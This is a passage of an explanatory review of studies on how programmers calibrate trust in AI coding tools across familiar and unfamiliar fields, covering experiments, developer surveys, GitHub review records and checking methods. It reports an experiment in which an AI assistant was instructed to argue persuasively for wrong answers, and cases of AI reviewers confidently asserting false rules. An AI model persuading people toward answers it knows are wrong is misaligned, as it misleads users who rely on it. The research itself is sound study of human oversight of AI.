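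None of these experiments gave the same programmers faulty code from inside and outside their field. That would be the closest test of why one person finds a tool unreliable at familiar work and impressive elsewhere. A researcher could plant errors in database code and refund rules, then give both to database programmers and insurance specialists. If each group caught more errors in its own field, general ability could not explain the difference.

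Programmers may also understand their own code less well when they write it with AI. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 69 students, researchers and professionals each did one programming task with AI and one without, then answered questions about the code they had just produced. With AI, the median share of the task they completed more than doubled, but the median share of questions they answered correctly was 87.5%, compared with 100% without it.

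That is a modest loss, and some of it may be because the participants had more finished code to answer questions about. They also answered straight after the task, so the study didn't measure how much they would remember months later, when they might have to review a change to the same code. Programmers usually know their own code better than anyone else. If an AI writes more of it, they may miss errors there that they would once have caught.

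## Experiments on how people adjust their trust

A programmer who catches an AI's error still has to decide how much to trust its next answer. The Gell-Mann amnesia claim is that catching an error in one subject doesn't make people more skeptical about others. Several experiments, mostly outside programming, have tracked how people's trust changes with experience. They suggest that people rely less on an AI once they know it has been wrong, but that they often have no way to tell that it was wrong.

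### An assistant with a bad record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants got about half right, no better than guessing. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day 10 size. The correct answer is day 9, though day 5 is a tempting answer.

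Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the assistant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others never did.

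The table shows how often people switched in the last conversation. A dash means that the researchers didn't test that record.

| Experiment | Last question | Told the correct answers? | Assistant always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | The one they were least sure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | The one they were least sure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
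| 3 (106 students) | The correct answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | The correct answer they were surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | One they were sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the third experiment, the assistant had its hardest task, which was to talk people out of a correct answer in which they had, on average, 95% confidence. Among those who had learned the correct answers along the way, 67% gave in to an assistant that had been right until then, but only 21% gave in to one that had been wrong. Among those who got no feedback, and so couldn't see the assistant's record, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

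However, people who knew from feedback that the good assistant had been right four times were more likely to believe it when it was then wrong.

Even with feedback, people didn't adjust as much as they could have. If an assistant is always wrong about questions with two possible answers, the sensible response is to pick the other answer. But in the first experiment, people still followed the always-wrong assistant 61% of the time on the question they were least sure of. Jones and colleagues estimated that, given how unsure people were, about 40% would have switched by chance.

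The fourth experiment compared an AI with human advisers, who were other participants. In the first conversation, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. In the last conversation, they switched 90% of the time when the AI had a record of always being right, and 55% when it had a record of being right half the time. For human advisers, the corresponding drop from 51% to 45% was too small to distinguish from chance.

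People may therefore draw stronger conclusions from an AI's record than from a person's. But the human advisers were much worse at explaining answers, even correct ones, so they may have been unable to benefit from a good record.

### What feedback has to do with forgetting

These results suggest that people learn something from a source's errors. Participants who knew the assistant had been wrong relied on it less for a new question a few minutes later. However, all the questions were similar puzzles. Crichton's reader turns from an article on physics to one on Palestine, and people may not apply the lesson across such different subjects.

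The experiments also suggest how someone could trust a tool more on unfamiliar subjects without forgetting its errors on familiar ones. When the insurance programmer sees that the tool has counted a policy twice, his own knowledge gives him the feedback that the researchers gave their participants. His trust in the tool's database code will fall. He gets no such feedback on refund rules, so his trust in the tool's refund code may stay at its initial level, which seems to be high for AI. The database errors should lower his trust in the refund code only if the tool's reliability in the two fields is related, and he may not know whether it is.

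One result from the groups without feedback is closer to Crichton's story. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, people who disagreed with the always-right assistant switched to its answer 83% of the time. Those who disagreed with the always-wrong assistant switched 53% of the time, so they resisted many of its false claims. Yet they did not become more doubtful of the assistant itself, and in the last conversation they followed it just as often as the other group followed the always-right one.

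Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. That caution was reasonable, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who is often wrong when they feel certain can't learn much from a disagreement with an AI about which of them is mistaken.

An expert's confidence should be a better guide than that. A programmer who can show on paper that a policy appears twice in the total doesn't need anyone to confirm it. But the experiments can't show whether an expert's own certainty lowers trust as much as an official answer does. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly in those subjects, but were no harder to persuade to change an answer. Only 3% of these ratings were "advanced",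 so few participants were likely to be real experts.

People also followed an assistant they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, they gave the always-wrong assistant an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, so they evidently hadn't forgotten its errors, but they still followed it most of the time in the last conversation.

The task differed from coding in ways that could matter. Code sometimes crashes, which gives even a novice some feedback. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for wrong answers as persuasively as it could, whereas a coding tool's mistakes are usually accidental. The conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. A programmer who has to maintain the code has more reason to be careful, and may use the same tool for months.

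### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

To test Gell-Mann amnesia properly, researchers have to observe the same person on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. Two laboratory studies did this with students, but neither involved programming.

Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, asked 30 students for their opinions on eight issues in the news. Half the students came from chemical or environmental engineering. Four issues, such as the dangers of long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS, required some knowledge of chemistry. The other four, such as whether to ban TikTok, did not.

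For each issue, students gave an opinion, read five short texts and said whether they had changed their minds. Some of the texts came from an AI and some from people. The researchers then labeled each text as AI or human and asked again, but they swapped the labels for half of the issues.

Li and colleagues report that students were less likely to change their minds about the chemistry issues. Interviews suggested that students without the relevant background couldn't follow the reasoning in the texts, so they relied on the conclusions and tended to keep their first opinion. The chemistry students were more likely to examine the science itself. People may therefore keep an opinion because they know a subject well or because they understand too little to be persuaded by an argument.

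The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of issue is weak. When the researchers modelled what predicted a change of mind, they did not list whether the issue required chemistry among the significant predictors. They did list familiarity, and students changed their minds less when an issue felt familiar.

This study can't show whether experts catch more of an AI's errors, because the researchers had checked all the texts and they contained no known errors. The study did include one kind of false information, the swapped labels about who had written each text, and everyone believed them, even chemistry students reading about chemistry. Knowing a subject helps people judge claims about it, but doesn't necessarily help them tell where a text came from.

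*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) measured reliance more directly. 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, from formal logic to European history. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right, saw advice from GPT-3.5 and could then change their estimates. The advice was labelled as coming from either an AI chatbot or an expert, and some students also saw the reasoning behind it. After each question, the students learned the correct answer.

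Zhang calculated how far each student moved towards the recommended answer:

weight on advice = (probability after advice − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

A student who gives the recommended answer a 40% chance before seeing the advice and 70% afterwards has moved halfway to certainty, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. If the student ignores the advice, its weight is 0.

Students gave the advice about 0.06 more weight on topics they were uncomfortable with than on comfortable ones. Gell-Mann amnesia would produce a difference in this direction, but so would sensible judgment. Someone who can only guess at a question about European history loses little by deferring to an AI that is right more often than a guess would be.

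The students also relied on the AI too little overall. They gave its advice an average weight of 0.37, but would have scored best with 0.61. The extra weight they gave it on topics they were uncomfortable with was far too small to close that gap. When students read the advice and still gave the recommended answer less than a 10% chance, that answer was right 42% of the time.

Zhang's result counts against the assumption that people trust AI too much on subjects they know little about. They can trust it more on those subjects than on familiar ones and still trust it less than its accuracy justifies.

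The students also had a poor sense of which subjects the AI was good at. They underestimated it in 10 of the 25 subjects and overestimated it in one, elementary mathematics. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy across subjects was only 0.34. After learning the correct answers, they gave more weight to advice when earlier advice had been more accurate. But large errors in their confidence persisted even after 40 questions, so feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration.

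Differences in format could partly explain why Zhang's students were so reluctant to take an AI's advice when participants in the newer experiments were so easy to persuade. Zhang's students read a fixed answer, sometimes with reasons, and couldn't discuss it. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues also tested fixed answers without reasons, which changed people's minds 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. People may trust a chatbot more if it can answer their objections than if it only states a result.

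Zhang's students could also win money for accurate estimates, and they took part in April 2023, when chatbots were new to many people. The model was far weaker than current ones, so people who gave today's models the same weight on similar questions would under-use them even more. This doesn't carry over to code when an error is expensive, because the best weight for a quiz is worked out without including losses such as having to repay thousands of customers.

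### Students getting to know Copilot

In real programming, feedback arrives gradually and is often unclear. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, which about half had never used, in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*. The students worked on the code of IDLE, a simple editor for Python programs. The code has about 23,500 lines, and the students had already modified it in earlier projects.

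The participants answered the survey before and after a lecture in which the instructor showed Copilot getting things both right and wrong and gave them a small task to do with it. They then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, and answered the survey again.

| | Trusted Copilot more | No change | Trusted it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| After the ten-day project | 39% | 24% | 37% |

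Most of the students who changed their minds after the lecture became more trusting, but the project split students almost equally between gaining and losing trust. Of those whose trust had risen after the lecture, 40% said it fell during the project. Opposite changes like these can cancel out in an average. The average rating for the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 to 3.15 out of 5 over the whole study, and neither the change after the lecture nor the change after the project was statistically significant.

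The students' reasons suggest that they were responding to how Copilot performed. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code. Among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code, and 31% said that Copilot couldn't find the right part of the program to change. Of all the students, 37% said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do some of the work. Some of these students trusted it more than before, so they may have learned when to use it rather than just becoming more or less enthusiastic.

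One survey item comes close to measuring trust in unfamiliar code. Students rated how far they believed Copilot's output "even when I don't know for certain that it is correct". The average was 2.42 before the lecture and 2.55 after the project, when it was the lowest rating in the survey. On average, these students said they did not believe output they had not checked, and ten days of use hardly changed that.

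The trust people report may differ from how they act, as it did with the always-wrong assistant. Shah and colleagues didn't compare students' trust with how often Copilot was right, so it's unclear whose trust became better calibrated. They also had no group working without Copilot. All the students worked on one program, IDLE, so it's unclear whether a student who learned to distrust Copilot's changes to it would also have distrusted its work on a website.

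### Experts who misjudged their own speed

Experts can be badly calibrated even in code they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial that Bennett cited. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

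The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they took by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

The developers overrated the tool in the code they knew best, where experts are usually said to complain about it. But they misjudged the tool's effect on their time, not the correctness of its code. They may have caught every error in the AI's code without noticing how long the checking and fixing took.

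Developers who know a project well can often see that a change is wrong, but they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so their expertise gives them less feedback on speed than on errors. Perry and colleagues' participants, who felt sure that their insecure code was safe, also saw no result that could have corrected them.

METR's estimate of how much AI helps has since changed. In an experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) found that ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was precise enough to rule out a small slowdown. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

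METR considers these figures weak evidence and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have put people off.

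Developers seem to have had some sense of where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis of the new data, TFD (2026) estimated that AI made tasks 6% faster overall, but 12% faster when developers had predicted a large time saving.

Newer models help still more. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that gives an AI model extra training. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot didn't test work without AI, but it is another reason not to apply the 2025 slowdown to current tools.

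The developers' misjudgement is separate from the slowdown, and faster tools don't necessarily correct it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the survey asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The survey didn't time their work, so it can't show how accurate these answers were.

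METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking its staff were more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, unlike Crichton's reader, they applied a lesson about other people's mistaken impressions to their own work. But they may have overcorrected, or their jobs may have involved fewer tasks that AI does well.

### How to test the forgetting claim on programmers

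None of these experiments measured the same programmers' trust in both familiar and unfamiliar code. A researcher could do this by giving the same AI tool to database specialists who don't know an insurer's refund rules and to programmers who know those rules well but know little about databases.

The database specialists would start by estimating the chance that each of several refund functions written by the tool was correct. They would then accept the function, reject it, or give up part of their fee to have an expert check it. The last option would help the researchers distinguish trust from reliance.

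Next, they would review database code from the same tool. The researchers would randomly give each participant either correct code or code with errors obvious enough for nearly every specialist to catch. Finally, everyone would judge a new set of refund functions. Just before this, some would see a reminder of the database code and their conclusions about it.

The refund specialists would do the same with the two subjects swapped. If both groups behaved alike, the researchers could be more confident that the result didn't depend on something specific to databases or refunds.

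Suppose the database specialists would normally expect 90% of the refund functions to be correct, and that anyone who applied the lesson of the database errors would lower this to 80%. Their final estimates would then depend on what they did with those errors:

| What they reviewed | They forget the errors | They remember them but think them irrelevant to refunds | They carry the lesson over |
|---|---|---|---|
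| Correct database code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Faulty database code | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Faulty database code, followed by a reminder | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Without the reminder, people who forgot the errors would look the same as people who had considered them and decided they didn't matter. The reminder might also make people suspicious by hinting at what the researchers were looking for. To allow for this, the researchers would also remind some of the people who had seen correct code and check whether their estimates fell too.

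People who thought the database errors were irrelevant might be right. To find out, the researchers would also need to test many AI tools on both kinds of code and measure how closely the two error rates correlate.

Crichton's reader forgets as soon as he turns the page, but a programmer may not return to unfamiliar code for weeks. The researchers could also test the effect of this delay by asking half of the participants to judge the final functions immediately and the other half a month later. If only the group that waited had stopped taking the errors into account, ordinary forgetting would be a better explanation than the change of subject.

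## What surveys and project records show

The experiments tested people on code that researchers had chosen, while surveys and project records cover many more people doing their own work. In surveys, reviewers say they are more cautious about AI-written code than about human-written code, regardless of their experience. But on GitHub, people visibly take part in reviewing both kinds of code about equally often. Neither surveys nor project records show who catches more errors, because nobody knows how many errors people missed.

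### What reviewers say about AI-written code

In their October 2026 survey, Rahman and colleagues questioned 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI, and 58% had developed software for more than seven years. Each person answered matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers about both kinds.

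| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Usually approve after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Usually approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block a change if they ran out of time to check part of it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
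| Would approve that change and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Overall, 64.9% of people initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. The questions about blocking and noting doubts were about a part of the change that was probably right but the reviewer couldn't confirm.

Reviewers relied less on tests and more on their own reasoning when the code came from an AI. Some explained that AI-written tests can be superficial. But a reviewer can't reason through a critical case without knowing it exists. Someone who doesn't know about the insurer's cancellation penalty could think carefully about every case that occurs to them and still approve the faulty refund code. So reviewers may be depending most on a check that works badly for unfamiliar code.

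Many respondents seemed aware of this problem. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written pull requests were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its field, and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. The question was about what made approval harder, which may have encouraged complaints.

These answers seem to conflict with the experiments by Singh and colleagues and Butler and colleagues, in which labelling code as AI-written had no detectable effect on reviewers' judgements. Rahman and colleagues point out that a label changes only one thing, while people answering a survey think about everything that usually comes with AI-written code, such as the chance that the person who submitted it doesn't understand it. People may also describe themselves as stricter than they are.

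The survey can't show whether the lower trust was justified. Trusting AI-written pull requests less is good calibration if they contain more errors, but it could lead to under-reliance if they contain fewer.

### Changes that pass their tests

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports more answers from what appear to be the same 239 people, so it does not independently confirm the first set. Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automatic tests passed. The table shows how many said "likely" or "very likely".

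| Kind of change | Written by a human | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Making code faster | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| New features with complex logic | 11.7% | 7.5% |
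| Logins and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for reorganising code. Tests may not catch a small, accidental change in what the code does, so a reviewer who accepts reorganised code is partly trusting the author's claim that it still behaves the same way. The drops were small for the riskiest changes because few people would accept those from anyone without an explanation.

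The true differences are probably smaller than these. The question about AI always came second, and it asked specifically about further explanation from a human, so both the order and the wording could have lowered the ratings.

### Whether experienced developers trust AI less

If experts notice more of an AI's errors, experienced developers might be expected to trust it less. The evidence for this is weak.

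The largest survey is the annual one by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about trust in AI output. Of these, 48.0% said they trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not important decisions, and 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk work. Only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions too, while 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks.

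Stack Overflow adds up the first four answers to conclude that 87% have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% in 2025, but these figures aren't comparable. The 2025 survey asked about AI's accuracy, which 46% distrusted and 33% trusted, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Someone who trusts AI only after checking its work could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 but would count as trusting it in 2026. It is therefore unclear how much trust has recovered since Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that trust was falling as use rose.

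The most common answer in 2026 is that people trust AI only when they can verify its output. This is the opposite of Gell-Mann amnesia, because such people should trust AI less on subjects they don't know. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in familiar areas. But people can think they have verified code when they have only seen it produce a sensible refund.

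The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that distrust grew with experience in the 2025 survey. Among veteran developers, 20% highly distrusted AI's accuracy and 3% highly trusted it, but the share with high trust was also 3% among all respondents.

The Stack Overflow survey also doesn't use a random sample. According to Our World in Data, anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow finds respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In 2026, 64% of people said they visited the site less for simple questions. Developers who now ask an AI all their questions are probably less likely to see the survey, so it may underestimate how much developers trust AI.

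In the survey of reviewers, neither years of software development nor years of code review reliably predicted whether people trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. The typical drop in trust was one point on the rating scale in every group. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between review experience and reluctance to accept AI's changes, with a plausible range of −0.08 to 0.17. These results concern the difference between how people judge AI and human code, so an experienced reviewer who distrusts both could show no larger a difference than a beginner.

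A survey of researchers who write code for their science suggests why experienced people can seem more sceptical of AI. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* analyses responses from mid-2025, in which each researcher described one recent task they had used AI for. They rated how confident they were that the AI could do the task and that they could do it alone. Confidence in the AI was unrelated to programming experience (a correlation of −0.01), but confidence in themselves rose with experience (0.28). Researchers with less than about four years' experience tended to be more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience tended to be more confident in themselves.

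Experienced programmers may therefore be less impressed by AI because they could do the work themselves, not because they are more suspicious of it. This fits the explanation that a tool seems most useful where the alternative is worst. However, all respondents described a task for which they had chosen to use AI, so the survey would have missed any distrust that led experienced researchers to avoid AI for other tasks.

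### How researchers check code for their science

These researchers are useful for studying Gell-Mann amnesia because they are experts in their scientific fields but vary widely in programming expertise. Nearly all worked or studied at US universities, and their median programming experience was six years. A researcher can be an expert on the analysis but close to a novice at the code. For example, one knew SAS better but had to use R, a language for statistics, because nobody else in the research group used SAS.

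The survey's 506 usable accounts mentioned these checks, among others. Many people described more than one.

| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Looking at its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a graph it produced | 16.2% |
| Using knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Comparing the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
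| Asking another person to check it | 2.0% |

Some researchers who ran the code had a way to tell whether the result was wrong. One checked whether a table of numbers was symmetric, as it should have been. Another tried the code on a small dataset with a known answer, and a third made two tiny files of invented data with obvious answers. People can make checks like these without understanding every line of code if they know what the result should be.

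Of the 88 people who had used AI to fix a bug, 31 mentioned no check except running the code. But code may still produce a wrong number after the error message disappears. One researcher used a function with "heavy math that I didn't fully understand" and tested only whether it behaved as expected. Another admitted reading less of the code as it became more complicated, although errors in complicated code are probably the hardest to see in the output.

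Simple checks are sometimes enough. A researcher who asks for thicker lines on a graph can see whether they are thicker. But someone who asks an AI to merge two datasets may not notice that a few hundred rows have disappeared.

More experienced programmers did not report more or different checks. People who felt confident about judging the AI's output did not report more checks either. Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI (a correlation of 0.33) and their own ability to do the task (0.30). Some people may have left out checks, since they were writing short answers from memory. Even so, a researcher's confidence in judging a piece of code seems to be poor evidence of how they checked it.

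Very few people asked anyone else to look at the code. Asking was already uncommon in science, so AI may not be the cause. But software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* described asking an AI first, which can replace asking a colleague. A programmer who asks an AI instead of a claims handler how refunds work misses a chance for feedback from someone who knows, although the claims handler could still provide it in a later check.

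Most of the researchers used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few had coding agents. Current agents can run code and write tests themselves, so researchers may now spend more time deciding whether an agent's checks are good enough.

### What reviewers do on GitHub

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, Duma and colleagues found that people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The share might be expected to be higher for AI-written code if reviewers are as cautious as they say.

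However, people took part differently in reviews of human and agent work. Humans were the only reviewers for 25% of the reviewed pull requests written by humans, but 8% of those written by agents. About 26% of the comments people made on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. Someone who wrote an instruction such as "fix this test" might have found an error or just seen an automatic warning. The other comments don't necessarily show careful reading either, because the researchers counted remarks such as "thanks" as human review.

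Duma and colleagues also warn that people may have read some of the 61% of agents' pull requests that had no recorded review. Someone can read a change without commenting, and the researchers counted a silent approval as no review.

Greater caution could even lead to fewer comments. Rahman and colleagues asked people to rank eight review activities by time spent. For AI-written pull requests, respondents ranked running the code themselves higher (its average position moved from 6.0 to 4.9) and writing feedback lower (from 5.3 to 6.1). A reviewer who spends an hour running an agent's code before approving it can look the same in GitHub's records as one who approves it without opening it.

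The surveys and the records also cover different people. Someone who volunteers for a survey about code review may care about it more than the average project owner. Survey respondents described what they do with pull requests they review, while the records include many that may never have had a reviewer.

It is also unclear whether human oversight is becoming stronger or weaker. The fall in unreviewed agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues found suggests it is becoming stronger. But they cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented less. Both could be true, since a project could start requiring a human review for every change while its reviewers grow used to approving them. Reviewers might also approve more because the agents have improved.

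Other records conflict too. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests received less discussion, even per line of code, and that projects accepted them several times faster. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code. Agarwal and colleagues warn that equally reasonable ways of analysing their own data can give opposite results.

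### Errors that nobody recorded

Even perfect records of reviewers' comments would not show what share of errors they caught, because a thorough review of good code and a poor review of bad code can both produce few comments. Similarly, if AI-written code receives more comments than human-written code, it may contain more errors, or reviewers may be reading it more closely.

Surveys have the same gap, and people can also misjudge their own work, as the developers in METR's first trial did with their speed. Time spent looking at code isn't a substitute for a hit rate either, because people in the eye-tracking experiment looked longer at code labelled as AI-written without reading it more thoroughly.

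Surveys can show which checks people say they use and whether their attitudes vary with experience. Project records can show whether a review left any trace. Researchers would need another source of information to estimate how many errors reviewers miss.

One way to estimate how many errors reviewers have missed is to have two people review the same code independently. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests a hit rate of about 50%. If so, the code contains about 20 errors (10 ÷ 0.5). Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about four remain.

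This estimate is reliable only if an error that one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Two database programmers who don't know the refund rules will tend to miss the same errors in refund code. They could find almost exactly the same errors, which would suggest that they had found nearly everything, even though neither had noticed the missing penalty. The method would work better with a programmer and an insurance specialist, but they might find such different errors that the estimate would be far too high.

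Researchers could also follow accepted changes for months and count the errors that people later fix. This would reveal some of what reviewers missed and, unlike a survey, would let researchers compare experts and novices on real work. But the count would leave out errors that nobody noticed, which might include a refund that is 0.90 too low.

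## What helps people check code they could not have written

Someone who can't see an error in code can still learn about it another way, such as from a failing test or a person who knows the field. Novices lack this feedback. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't provide it, so a remedy should do more than make people suspicious. The marketing professionals who checked an AI's data analyses saw such a warning with every task but didn't consistently catch any of the flaws.

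### Practice with planted bugs

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* describes an exercise for 917 students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task in plain English, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, and GPT-4o mini wrote the code. The course's software ran the code against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the software usually replaced it with a version containing a small inserted bug, such as counting every negative number twice.

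Students could edit the code or write a new prompt. The table shows how they responded when the first answer in a session was faulty. A session was one student's attempt at one task, and there were 2,636 sessions.

| | Natural bug | Inserted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Wrote a new prompt first | 52% | 31% |
| Fixed the problem with that response | 51% | 90% |
| Median size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |

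Inserted bugs were easier to fix because the code had been correct just before the software changed it. Natural bugs often came from a vague or mistaken prompt, and many students responded by describing the task more fully. The students tended to choose a suitable kind of repair without being told which kind of bug they had.

However, the software also showed the students a failing test, so they knew the code was wrong and had an example of where it went wrong. The 90% figure therefore measures how well they repaired errors, not how often they would have noticed them. The study also had no comparison group and no later test, so it can't show whether the practice made students better at finding bugs.

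Practice at counting negative numbers won't teach anyone an insurer's refund rules either. But an insurer could use the same method by planting errors in refund code, asking its programmers to review it without a failing test, and then telling them what they missed. The programmers would learn something about refunds and find out what share of the planted errors they had caught.

### Tests and specifications

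Running code shows whether it crashes, but not whether its result is right. To check the result, a tester needs a way of knowing the correct answer, which software researchers call an oracle. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work, rarely cause failures that automatic tools can detect.

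People can provide an oracle by writing down correct answers in advance. An executable specification records these answers as examples, each with a situation and the required result, and a computer checks the code against them. A claims handler who can't program could work out a few refunds by hand, including one for a leap year. The faulty refund function would fail the leap-year example even if nobody understood its code.

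In March 2026, Zietsman compared specifications like these with AI reviewers in three small experiments. Each experiment used five Python functions, all with one planted bug, and each AI reviewed every function five times without seeing the specifications. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step too early, and Claude caught them in every review.

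Each function in the second experiment broke a convention of a particular field. Claude always caught three of the five bugs, including the insurance one, and caught a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never caught the fifth, which was in a function that estimated interest rates between known points. The function drew a straight line between the points, but the convention in bond markets is to use logarithms. In all five reviews, Claude raised an unrelated concern about the order of the data and declared the function correct.

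The third experiment used more obscure conventions and four AI tools. The table shows how many of five reviews caught each bug.

| What the function had to get right | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When a "gas day" in the energy trade begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
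| The check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The cost of a customer's electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The aircraft function required 45 minutes of reserve fuel for jets and 30 for piston aircraft, the reverse of the actual rule. In all five reviews, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. The reviews could have made a user who didn't know the rule more confident in the faulty code.

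The specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but the person who wrote them knew where the bugs were. This shows that a specification works if it contains the right rule, not that people will think to include it. Every function was faulty, so the experiments can't show how often the AI reviewers would have raised false alarms. The few functions tested are also weak evidence of detection rates in general. Newer models may have learned more of these rules, but they can't have learned an insurer's private contract from public data.

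An AI reviewer can check code against a rule that someone gives it. When Zietsman first ran the second experiment, comments in the code stated the correct conventions, and Claude compared the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the comments to test what Claude knew without them. A programmer could give an AI reviewer the insurer's contract along with the refund code. The reviewer may still make mistakes. Zietsman also cites research in which AI reviewers often rejected correct code when comparing it with written requirements.

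Specifications can also miss errors. If the claims handler misunderstands the contract, code that gives the wrong refund will pass the tests. If an AI agent writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same false assumption in each, so the tests will miss the error.

### AI reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could help people find errors in another model's code. The OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and then rate CriticGPT's criticisms, partly by whether it had caught those bugs.

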